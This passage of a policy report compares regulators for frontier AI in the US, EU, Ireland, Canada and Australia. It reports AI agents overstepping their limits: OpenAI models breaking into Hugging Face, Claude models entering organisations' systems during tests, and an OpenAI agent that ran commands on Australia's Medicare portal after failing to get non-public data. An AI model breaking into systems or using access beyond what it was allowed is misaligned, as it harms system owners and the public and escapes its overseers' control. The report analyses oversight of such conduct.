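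Other bills in Congress would deal with parts of the problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing, according to De Mooy. She also mentions the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident. Conner describes two more, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to limit when the government may restrict a model.

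Amodei's outline would let the government act earliest. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed that frontier developers assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their labs. The government could block a risky training run before the model was finished and could be released or stolen. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

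### The plan for an industry-funded watchdog

The plan closest to the White House would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) quotes a supporter's summary of how such a body works. Membership is compulsory, and its rules have the force of law. The supervising agency can direct the body or veto its actions, and a punished member can appeal to that agency and then to a federal court.

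Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop an AI version of FINRA, which White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing in July, according to Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg. The body would report to the SEC. Its backers hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and developers annoyed by the events of June. Trump had not yet looked at the plan, and it was unclear what tests the body would run, who would fund it or how the SEC would supervise it. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) described the administration as still considering it.

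Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a more detailed plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would submit models to a Frontier AI Standards Body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

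Hassabis wants leading labs to fund the body. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, according to Fortune (2026). The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, so it would control who had to take part. California legislators added a supervisory board when they considered giving similar control to the Frontier Model Division.

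Hassabis also wants the watchdog to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow, as he explained in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Government supervision would be particularly important here because competitors that agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

Supporters of a FINRA-style body think it could keep up with AI better than an ordinary agency. The Washington Examiner piece argued that frontier AI moves on "a different clock" from federal rulemaking. An industry-funded body might also offer salaries closer to what the labs pay, which CAISI can hardly do on $10 million a year.

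The administration would probably need Congress to create a federal AI regulator. According to Fortune, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, which may be why the plan involves it. But that authority concerns the securities business and does not obviously let the SEC require a company, even a publicly traded one, to submit a language model for testing.

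Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, objects on more basic grounds because he considers FINRA itself unconstitutional. The courts have not gone that far. In 2024, in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the watchdog could test models and write standards, but it might have to wait for the SEC before shutting a developer out of the American market, which would be awkward in an emergency.

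The SEC also has little experience of the relevant dangers. New York chose a financial regulator too, but its Department of Financial Services had already written cybersecurity and AI rules for the companies it supervises. If SEC officials could not tell whether a test for biological risks was any good, they would struggle to notice when the watchdog had become too lenient.

### Would the industry control its own regulator?

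David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November outline "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes a regulator that comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In July, just after a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot alarmed investors, Sacks had complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly because people were pushing for government approval of AI models.

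It is easy to see why people might suspect that Hassabis's plan favors large AI companies. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised it, and companies rarely welcome a regulator they expect to hurt them. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also broadly agree on outside testing and a single national system, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A large developer can cope with a month's delay and pay a team of compliance lawyers more easily than a newcomer can. Federal rules might also replace stricter state ones.

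Their support has a more ordinary explanation. In June, Anthropic lost its best products for 19 days, and OpenAI had to change a launch at short notice. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. A developer in that position might well prefer a regulator with published rules, even strict ones. Rules limited to frontier models would also apply mainly to the companies asking for them, at least until a smaller rival caught up.

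Sacks's charge fits some proposals better than others. Under Amodei's outline, the government would decide whether to block a training run, whereas the FINRA model would have developers pay the organisation that judges their products. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA tries to address the problem by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. The three experts warn that this may not be enough, because the public governors' conflicts of interest can change and shift the board towards the industry.

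Under one proposal, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that any evaluator could use, but would not fund the work of deciding what counts as safe or properly tested. This looks like a better safeguard than board seats alone, because a developer could not pressure the people writing the standards by threatening to stop paying. However, someone else would have to fund those people every year, and CAISI's experience suggests that Congress may not be generous.

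Security agencies could also capture the watchdog. Its early access to every leading lab's models would make it an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. Nguyen and colleagues fear that it could become a branch of the intelligence services without the legal controls that usually apply to them. But if it avoided secret work altogether, it might miss the models' most dangerous abilities.

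The informal system is also open to private influence. The June letter came after an American company approached senior officials, according to Mayer Brown. The company's warning may have been sincere, but Anthropic had no public hearing at which to answer it. A developer that wanted to slow down a competitor could approach officials in the same way.

### Who controls Commerce, and who would control the watchdog

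| Question | Commerce Department | SEC-supervised watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The President appoints the secretary with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the secretary at will | Undecided; at FINRA, the board hires the chief executive |
| Who pays? | Congress, through yearly appropriations | Developers, under Hassabis's plan; undecided in the administration's |
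| Can it make binding rules? | CAISI cannot; the department's export-control bureau can | Yes, if it follows FINRA, under the SEC's supervision |
| Can it punish? | CAISI cannot; the export-control bureau can penalise companies that break export rules | Yes, if it follows FINRA |
| Who can overrule it? | The President, Congress and, within limits, the courts | The SEC, then federal courts; Congress could change the law |

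The Commerce Department staff who understand frontier models best work at CAISI and have no power over developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can act within hours to stop a company from serving its customers, but its tools were designed for goods and technology crossing borders. The 2018 export law also exempts the bureau's decisions from much of the ordinary court review of agency action, which makes them harder for a developer to challenge as careless or unreasonable. The developer can still argue that the bureau exceeded its legal powers.

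The watchdog would be more independent of the White House, but a president could still influence it through the SEC. After the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission, a president can probably fire SEC commissioners at will and appoint others who would veto the watchdog's rules. Developers would also have influence through their money and any seats on the board. A statute could limit both kinds of influence by specifying how the watchdog chooses its board, guaranteeing its access to models and requiring the SEC to publish its reasons for overruling the watchdog's decisions.

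## The European AI Office and Ireland's coordinating office

The European AI Office can already do much of what the American proposals would need a new statute to allow. It can demand documents from frontier developers, test their models, and prepare the case for a fine or a recall. It is part of the technology department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than a separate regulator. Ireland did almost the opposite in July 2026, when it created a legally separate AI Office with its own board but left inspections and fines to other regulators.

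### What the European office supervises

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models". These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of models "with systemic risk", the act's nearest equivalent to frontier models, must also test for severe dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

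The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the state's threshold.

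Amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, widened the AI Office's role beyond models. It now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. This includes ChatGPT, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If another company built a hospital scheduling tool on the same model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national regulator would supervise the tool. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The amendments exclude some uses from the office's sole charge, including law enforcement, border control and certain systems in financial institutions.

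### From a request for information to a recall

The duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers, which the AI Office exercises for it, become more severe in steps:

1. It can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance.
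2. If that is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The Commission can then tell the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.
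4. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, refuses access or disobeys an order.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A large developer could be fined far more for ignoring a letter from the European Commission than for breaking its own safety framework in California, where the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

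Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a single fine.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the 2026 amendments also let the office inspect premises and interview people, but only for the AI systems that it alone oversees. For the models themselves, the office still has to rely on documents and technical access.

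### The code of practice and incident reports

The act states the duties for frontier models in broad terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code with the AI Office's help. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

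*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore puts more pressure on developers than guidance from California's Frontier Model Division would have, since developers would only have had to "consider" that guidance.

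The act requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Type of incident involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
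| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The imaginary company that discovered the theft of its model weights on 12 September would have to report it by 17 September. California and New York would probably require no report unless the theft hurt someone. The code's second category also covers cyberattacks by a model, so it fits the recent cases of misbehaving agents much better than the American definitions do.

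The AI Office also receives reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems that it alone oversees, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Employees and contractors can send it anonymous tips through a secure inbox, and companies that build on somebody else's model can complain about the model's provider. The office can therefore compare a company's reports with tips from its workers, whereas in California the two go to different departments. The general complaints tool is less useful for frontier AI, because it does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers.

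### The board, the forum and the scientific panel

Three bodies advise on enforcement, but none can order the AI Office to act. The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The office must consult the board before evaluating a model but does not need its consent. The Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society. It has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *AI Scientific Panel e Advisory Forum dell’Unione Europea*. A group that large is better suited to collecting opinions than to judging an urgent incident.

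The Scientific Panel is smaller and has a more specific role. Its 60 experts serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, with at most three citizens of any one country, according to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote a 2023 paper that gave an early definition of frontier models.

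The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but is not yet on the list. The alert must include the facts and the panel's reasons. After the office has informed the AI Board, the Commission can then use any of its powers over the provider. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

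Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and outside researchers find that it can plan cyberattacks. The panel could alert the Commission, which could then designate the model and bring it under the heavier duties without any change in the law. But the Commission could also do nothing. The California laws don't give any group of outside experts even this limited role.

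### The first four months of enforcement

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38, so about half the staff worked on other things. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. That is a small staff for supervising the world's largest AI companies, though California's Office of Emergency Services asked for only two posts.

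Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wanted the office to focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

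By 11 September, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. That day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the AI Office, with support from the Scientific Panel, sent both companies questions about the incidents.

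In follow-up questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

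Several news outlets called the October questions an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open them in December or January. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

A formal case would have to address the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because the break-ins happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That is a sensible policy, but a court might not accept the argument, because it is not obvious that anyone has "placed on the market" a model that escapes.

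A second argument, which may be safer for the Commission, is that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks of developing those models as well as of selling them. With this argument, the Commission would not have to show that an escape was a kind of release, though the companies could still reply that the exemption covers the tests.

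### Industrial policy, trade and independence

The case against housing the AI Office in the Commission is that the Commission has other interests in AI. It wants European companies to build and use more AI, and it negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, is also in charge of "tech sovereignty", which includes making Europe less dependent on American technology. An official in her department might be tempted to go easy on a European developer such as Mistral, or on an American one during a trade dispute.

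Enforcement and innovation work overlap in practice. When the AI Office reported to the Advisory Forum in November, it covered both. Two days later, according to Uuk, the AI Board heard from the EU's special envoy for industrial AI and discussed how to spread European AI products among small businesses. At the same meeting, it also discussed market surveillance and banned practices.

Pressure from Washington is easier to document than favouritism towards European companies. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners, who evidently thought the Commission might hesitate, then urged it to use its AI powers "with confidence and resolve".

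Defenders of the arrangement can point to the same Google fine, which the Commission announced despite the risk of retaliation. Commissioners may not take instructions from any national government, and the EU's courts can review their decisions. There is also a legal reason for using the Commission. Academics had proposed a separate European AI agency before the act passed, but since 1958 the EU's top court has limited how much discretion EU institutions can hand to outside bodies. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell takes a lot of discretion, so a separate agency might have had less power, even if it was more independent.

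This reply addresses the concern about power better than the one about independence. A court can cancel a fine that the Commission imposed for bad reasons, but a quiet decision not to open a case is much harder to challenge. The Scientific Panel's alerts help a little, because to do nothing after an alert, the Commission would have to ignore a written warning from its own experts. There is no good evidence so far that trade or industrial policy has changed a decision about a frontier model. The planned cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will test this much better than four months of letters have.

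Uuk also reports on an open letter to EU leaders in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. An independent agency with the same 38 safety staff would have the same problem.

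### Ireland's separate office

EU countries must enforce the AI Act for most products outside the AI Office's responsibility. Spain set up a dedicated agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), in 2023, before the Act was final. AESIA is a separate legal entity but is attached to the ministry for digital policy.

Ireland published a bill in June 2026 that divided AI oversight among existing regulators and created a new body to coordinate them. The bill passed without amendment, and President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July, according to Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026). It came into force on 31 July, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework*. The government named Paul Byrne, a former executive of the country's medical regulator, chief executive of the new body on 30 July and appointed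 its board in the first week of August.

The office's official name is Oifig IS na hÉireann, Irish for the AI Office of Ireland. Under the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), it can sue, be sued and own property, and it is independent in its work "subject to this Act". Its tasks are to coordinate the other regulators, support their joint investigations, help them find technical expertise, promote AI innovation and literacy, inform the public and advise the minister for enterprise. It also keeps a public register that records serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, and runs "sandboxes" where companies can try out new systems under supervision.

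Ireland's coordinating office does not inspect or fine companies. Ireland has 15 competent authorities for the AI Act, according to The Irish Times (2026). The Central Bank, for example, checks AI in financial services, and the Data Protection Commission deals with high-risk systems that affect people's rights over their personal data. If a bank's lending software mishandled customers' data, both might have an interest in the case. The coordinating office could bring them together, but their own officers would investigate.

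Those officers can inspect premises without warning, buy products under a cover identity, take them apart and, in some circumstances, demand source code. In the general procedure, an independent adjudicator decides whether a company broke the rules, and a fine takes effect only after the High Court confirms it. The highest fines, for banned uses of AI, are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

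A February draft would have given the office slightly more power by making it a market surveillance authority, the AI Act's term for a body that checks products and enforces the rules. Even then, the office would have had no sector of its own to supervise. The June bill dropped this designation, according to Mondaq (2026). That created a legal problem, because the AI Act requires each country's single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority. In the summer, lawyers expected the government to fix this with a ministerial order, which would satisfy the EU rule without giving the office any companies to supervise.

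The government is still adjusting the division of work. The Journal's *Media regulator to monitor breaches by AI that generates nude images* reports that the government agreed in November to draft amendments that would have the media regulator police AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new AI Office would not take on this work either.

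The European AI Office is responsible for the safety of frontier models. Ireland's coordinating office has a similar name but almost no role in that work, even though many leading AI developers have offices in Ireland.

### Who controls the two offices

| Question | European AI Office | AI Office of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The Commission appoints its senior officials and can move them to other posts | The board appoints the chief executive; the minister appoints the board; the act has separate procedures for removing each |
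| Who pays? | The EU budget | The Irish state |
| Can it make binding rules? | No, but the Commission can change the compute threshold | No; the minister makes regulations |
| Can it punish? | It prepares cases; the Commission decides on fines and recalls | No; the sector regulators start cases that can lead to fines |
| Who can overrule it? | The Commission; the EU's courts can cancel or change a fine | The minister, on some matters; parliament can change the law |

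Accounts differ on who chooses the chief executive of Ireland's coordinating office. According to Mondaq's analysis of the bill, the board does, but according to Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the minister does. The minister probably designated the first chief executive, Byrne, and the board will probably choose the next, since the act refers to a chief executive "designated or appointed" and the government announced Byrne's appointment several days before it announced the board.

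The minister appoints the board's seven members on the recommendation of the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body. The minister can also direct the office to follow government policy on AI, but not when it coordinates regulators, helps them cooperate or finds them expertise. Such directions can therefore mainly cover the promotion of AI, public information and the sandboxes, where government influence does less harm. The February draft included a levy to help pay for the system. The final act does not, so the office and many of the regulators it coordinates will have to compete for public money.

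## Canada's departmental commissioner and Australia's planned regulator

Canada and Australia both first gave AI safety to the department that helps industry grow. A Canadian bill would have let the industry minister name one of the department's own officials as AI and Data Commissioner, but the bill died in January 2025. Australia's industry department got an AI Safety Institute with no legal powers. Then an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, and on 10 November 2026 the government announced a separate regulator that could penalise developers.

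### A commissioner chosen by the minister

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. It covered "high-impact" AI systems and left that term to be defined in later regulations. Companies responsible for such systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, keep records, and notify the minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to.

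The act gave most of its powers to a minister, who would have been the Minister of Industry unless the cabinet chose somebody else. The minister could designate a senior official in the department as AI and Data Commissioner, but did not have to. The commissioner would have had only the powers that the minister delegated, which could have included ordering a company to:

- hand over its records;
- carry out an audit or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense, if it appeared to have broken the act;
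- fix the problems that the audit found;
- stop using a high-impact system, or stop offering it to others, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

The last of these was a shutdown power, which California's Frontier Model Division would not have had. The official would not have needed a judge's approval first, and the minister could have filed the order with the Federal Court to make it enforceable like the court's own orders. However, nothing in the act would have stopped a minister from taking the power back if the commissioner used it on a company the minister did not want shut down.

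The commissioner could not have made regulations. The cabinet would have defined high-impact systems and set up a scheme of administrative fines. The minister would have had a smaller power to make rules on matters such as record-keeping, and could not have delegated it. Serious cases would have gone to public prosecutors. A company convicted of breaking its main duties would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. For the most serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, the maximum would have been C$25 million or 5%.

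### One department with two jobs

Critics, including Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the commissioner would not be independent. The industry department funds and promotes Canadian AI companies, so its minister might have had to decide whether to audit a company soon after announcing an investment in it. Conflicts of this kind have led governments to split up agencies in other fields. For privacy, by contrast, Bill C-27 would have given new powers to the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament and not to a minister.

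The government replied in a 2023 companion paper that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate it from the department's other work and let the commissioner build expertise. The point about expertise was reasonable, but the separation would have been limited because the same minister would have supervised both the commissioner and the department's other work, and could have left the post empty.

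In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a long set of amendments. They listed classes of high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose AI, which the original text had not addressed. They also described the commissioner's functions more fully and made it easier to share information with other regulators. Critics had complained that the commissioner's role was vague and that it was not independent. The amendments addressed the first complaint much better than the second, because the commissioner would still have been an official in the minister's department.

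Bill C-27 was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and every government bill still before it. Bill C-27 had been before Parliament for two and a half years. It also contained a large reform of privacy law, and the AI rules were delayed while members argued about both.

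Canada opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024, again in the industry department, with C$50 million over five years. The institute does research and cannot give developers orders. The government had also issued a voluntary code in 2023 for companies building advanced generative AI. In May 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. Solomon soon made clear he would put economic benefits ahead of regulation and would not bring the old act back in full. At the end of 2025, Canada had the institute and the voluntary code but no commissioner.

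### Australia's institute without powers

In 2025 Australia's Labor government also moved away from a general AI law, dropping plans for an act like the EU's, according to *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported that the government also gave up ten proposed mandatory guardrails and scrapped a promised advisory body after spending almost A$200,000 searching for experts to fill it.

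Most of the 64 specialists surveyed for the AI Legislation Stress Test, a 2025 study, had already found current law inadequate for all five AI threats it covered. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft. But he argued in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) that no regulator was dealing with the dangers of general-purpose models. These dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, do not belong to any one industry.

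The Australian government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to evaluate new AI capabilities and share its findings (Ayres and Charlton, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). The institute opened in early 2026. According to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, it had A$30 million and an advisory role with no statutory powers, so existing regulators would have to act on anything it found.

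Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the reliance on existing laws because AI has so many uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared this approach to regulating drones with road rules. Selvadurai's argument is convincing for a lending tool or a medical device, which already has a regulator, but weaker for an AI agent that its developer is still testing.

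The policy changed in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards. He set up an Office of AI inside his own department to coordinate their design, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The government did not yet know that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites the month before.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal that normally gave researchers aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's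 internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

That description comes from OpenAI's notice to the government, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare's, was entirely normal. That seems generous given the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data there.

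The slow disclosure did more political damage than the breach. Documents that the government tabled in Parliament on 23 November show where the time went:

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach; it did so during a review of past test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell the government |
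| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The notice made its way from an agency inbox to the Prime Minister's office |

OpenAI emailed its notice at 2.42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the country's cyber-intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. They still rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for the agency's minister stated that it had no regulatory implications.

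The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on the ninth day, after someone in the minister's office asked Services Australia whether it had contacted the institute. The agency had not, because it had treated the breach as a normal cybersecurity problem. As a result, the government's experts on AI behaviour were not involved in the first week of the response to its first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

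Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. A few days earlier, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the agency's agreement. He may have wanted time to secure the system. Still, a law that requires companies to report only to the government would let officials keep an embarrassing incident secret.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned to give notice even when its information was incomplete, and that it would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

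A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under New York's 72-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report the breach within three days of noticing it, instead of the 29 it took, but it would still have taken 54 days to notice unless it had monitored its agents better. Government systems missed the intrusion too, and Albanese wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia would also need a broader definition of an incident than New York's or California's, which probably would not have covered this breach.

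### The rapid review

The Prime Minister's department led a multi-agency review of the incident. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but has not released the full report. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

The review recommended considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents involving AI agents. The Medicare breach would fit both descriptions. The review also proposed exploring legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and security weaknesses, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman.

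Officials will also consider changes to criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. It remains unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any existing law, according to Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Information Age reported that the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation by early November because they had received no formal report of a crime.

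Australia's Department of Home Affairs has ordered government agencies to check their systems by March 2027 for configuration weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to the technology news site iTnews.

### What the government announced and what it left open

Albanese announced the regulator on the same day. The government will include it in the AI bills it is already writing, according to *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026). The duties will apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Because they apply to the company, they could cover an unreleased model it is testing in San Francisco, like the one that entered the Medicare portal. They might not cover a developer with no business in Australia.

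| Subject | Announced | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | A new body focused on AI safety | Its name, head, host department and budget |
| Who is covered | Companies with the most sophisticated models | Whether the test will use compute, abilities, revenue or something else |
| Risk management | Companies must manage serious risks, keep security controls throughout development and use, and publish a safety framework | What counts as a serious risk |
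| Evaluation | Companies must allow independent evaluation of their models | How much access evaluators get, and when |
| Incidents | Companies must notify the government "rapidly" | The deadline and the definition of an incident |
| Penalties | "Significant" ones | The amounts, and whether directors could be liable |
| Timing | Legislation due in Parliament in 2027 | When the duties would begin |

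Companies would also have to keep up with new standards and rules as the technology changes. The announcement does not make clear whether the regulator, a minister or Parliament would write them.

The AI Safety Institute would remain in the industry department and give the regulator technical advice. Officials told Information Age that the institute would carry out the independent evaluations. The regulator could penalise a company that refused these tests, so they would have legal consequences for the first time.

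A parliamentary committee had recommended all six of the announced duties in October. Its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, followed around the end of November with 46 recommendations. The committee wants evaluators to work inside the labs with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Labs that train abroad, as the leading ones do, might meet the requirement through safety institutes in other countries. Australia would then need fewer evaluators but would depend on foreign governments for much of its evidence.

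The committee also recommended barring regulators from penalising a company based on information it had to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company based on other evidence. The protection should encourage honest reports, but it could be generous in a case like the Medicare breach, where officials knew nothing until OpenAI told them. The regulator would need to get its own evidence from server logs or from the company. Limiting the protection to reports that arrived on time would help.

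The law could still change a great deal, because Labor does not have a majority in the Senate and will need votes from other parties.

### Who will do the testing

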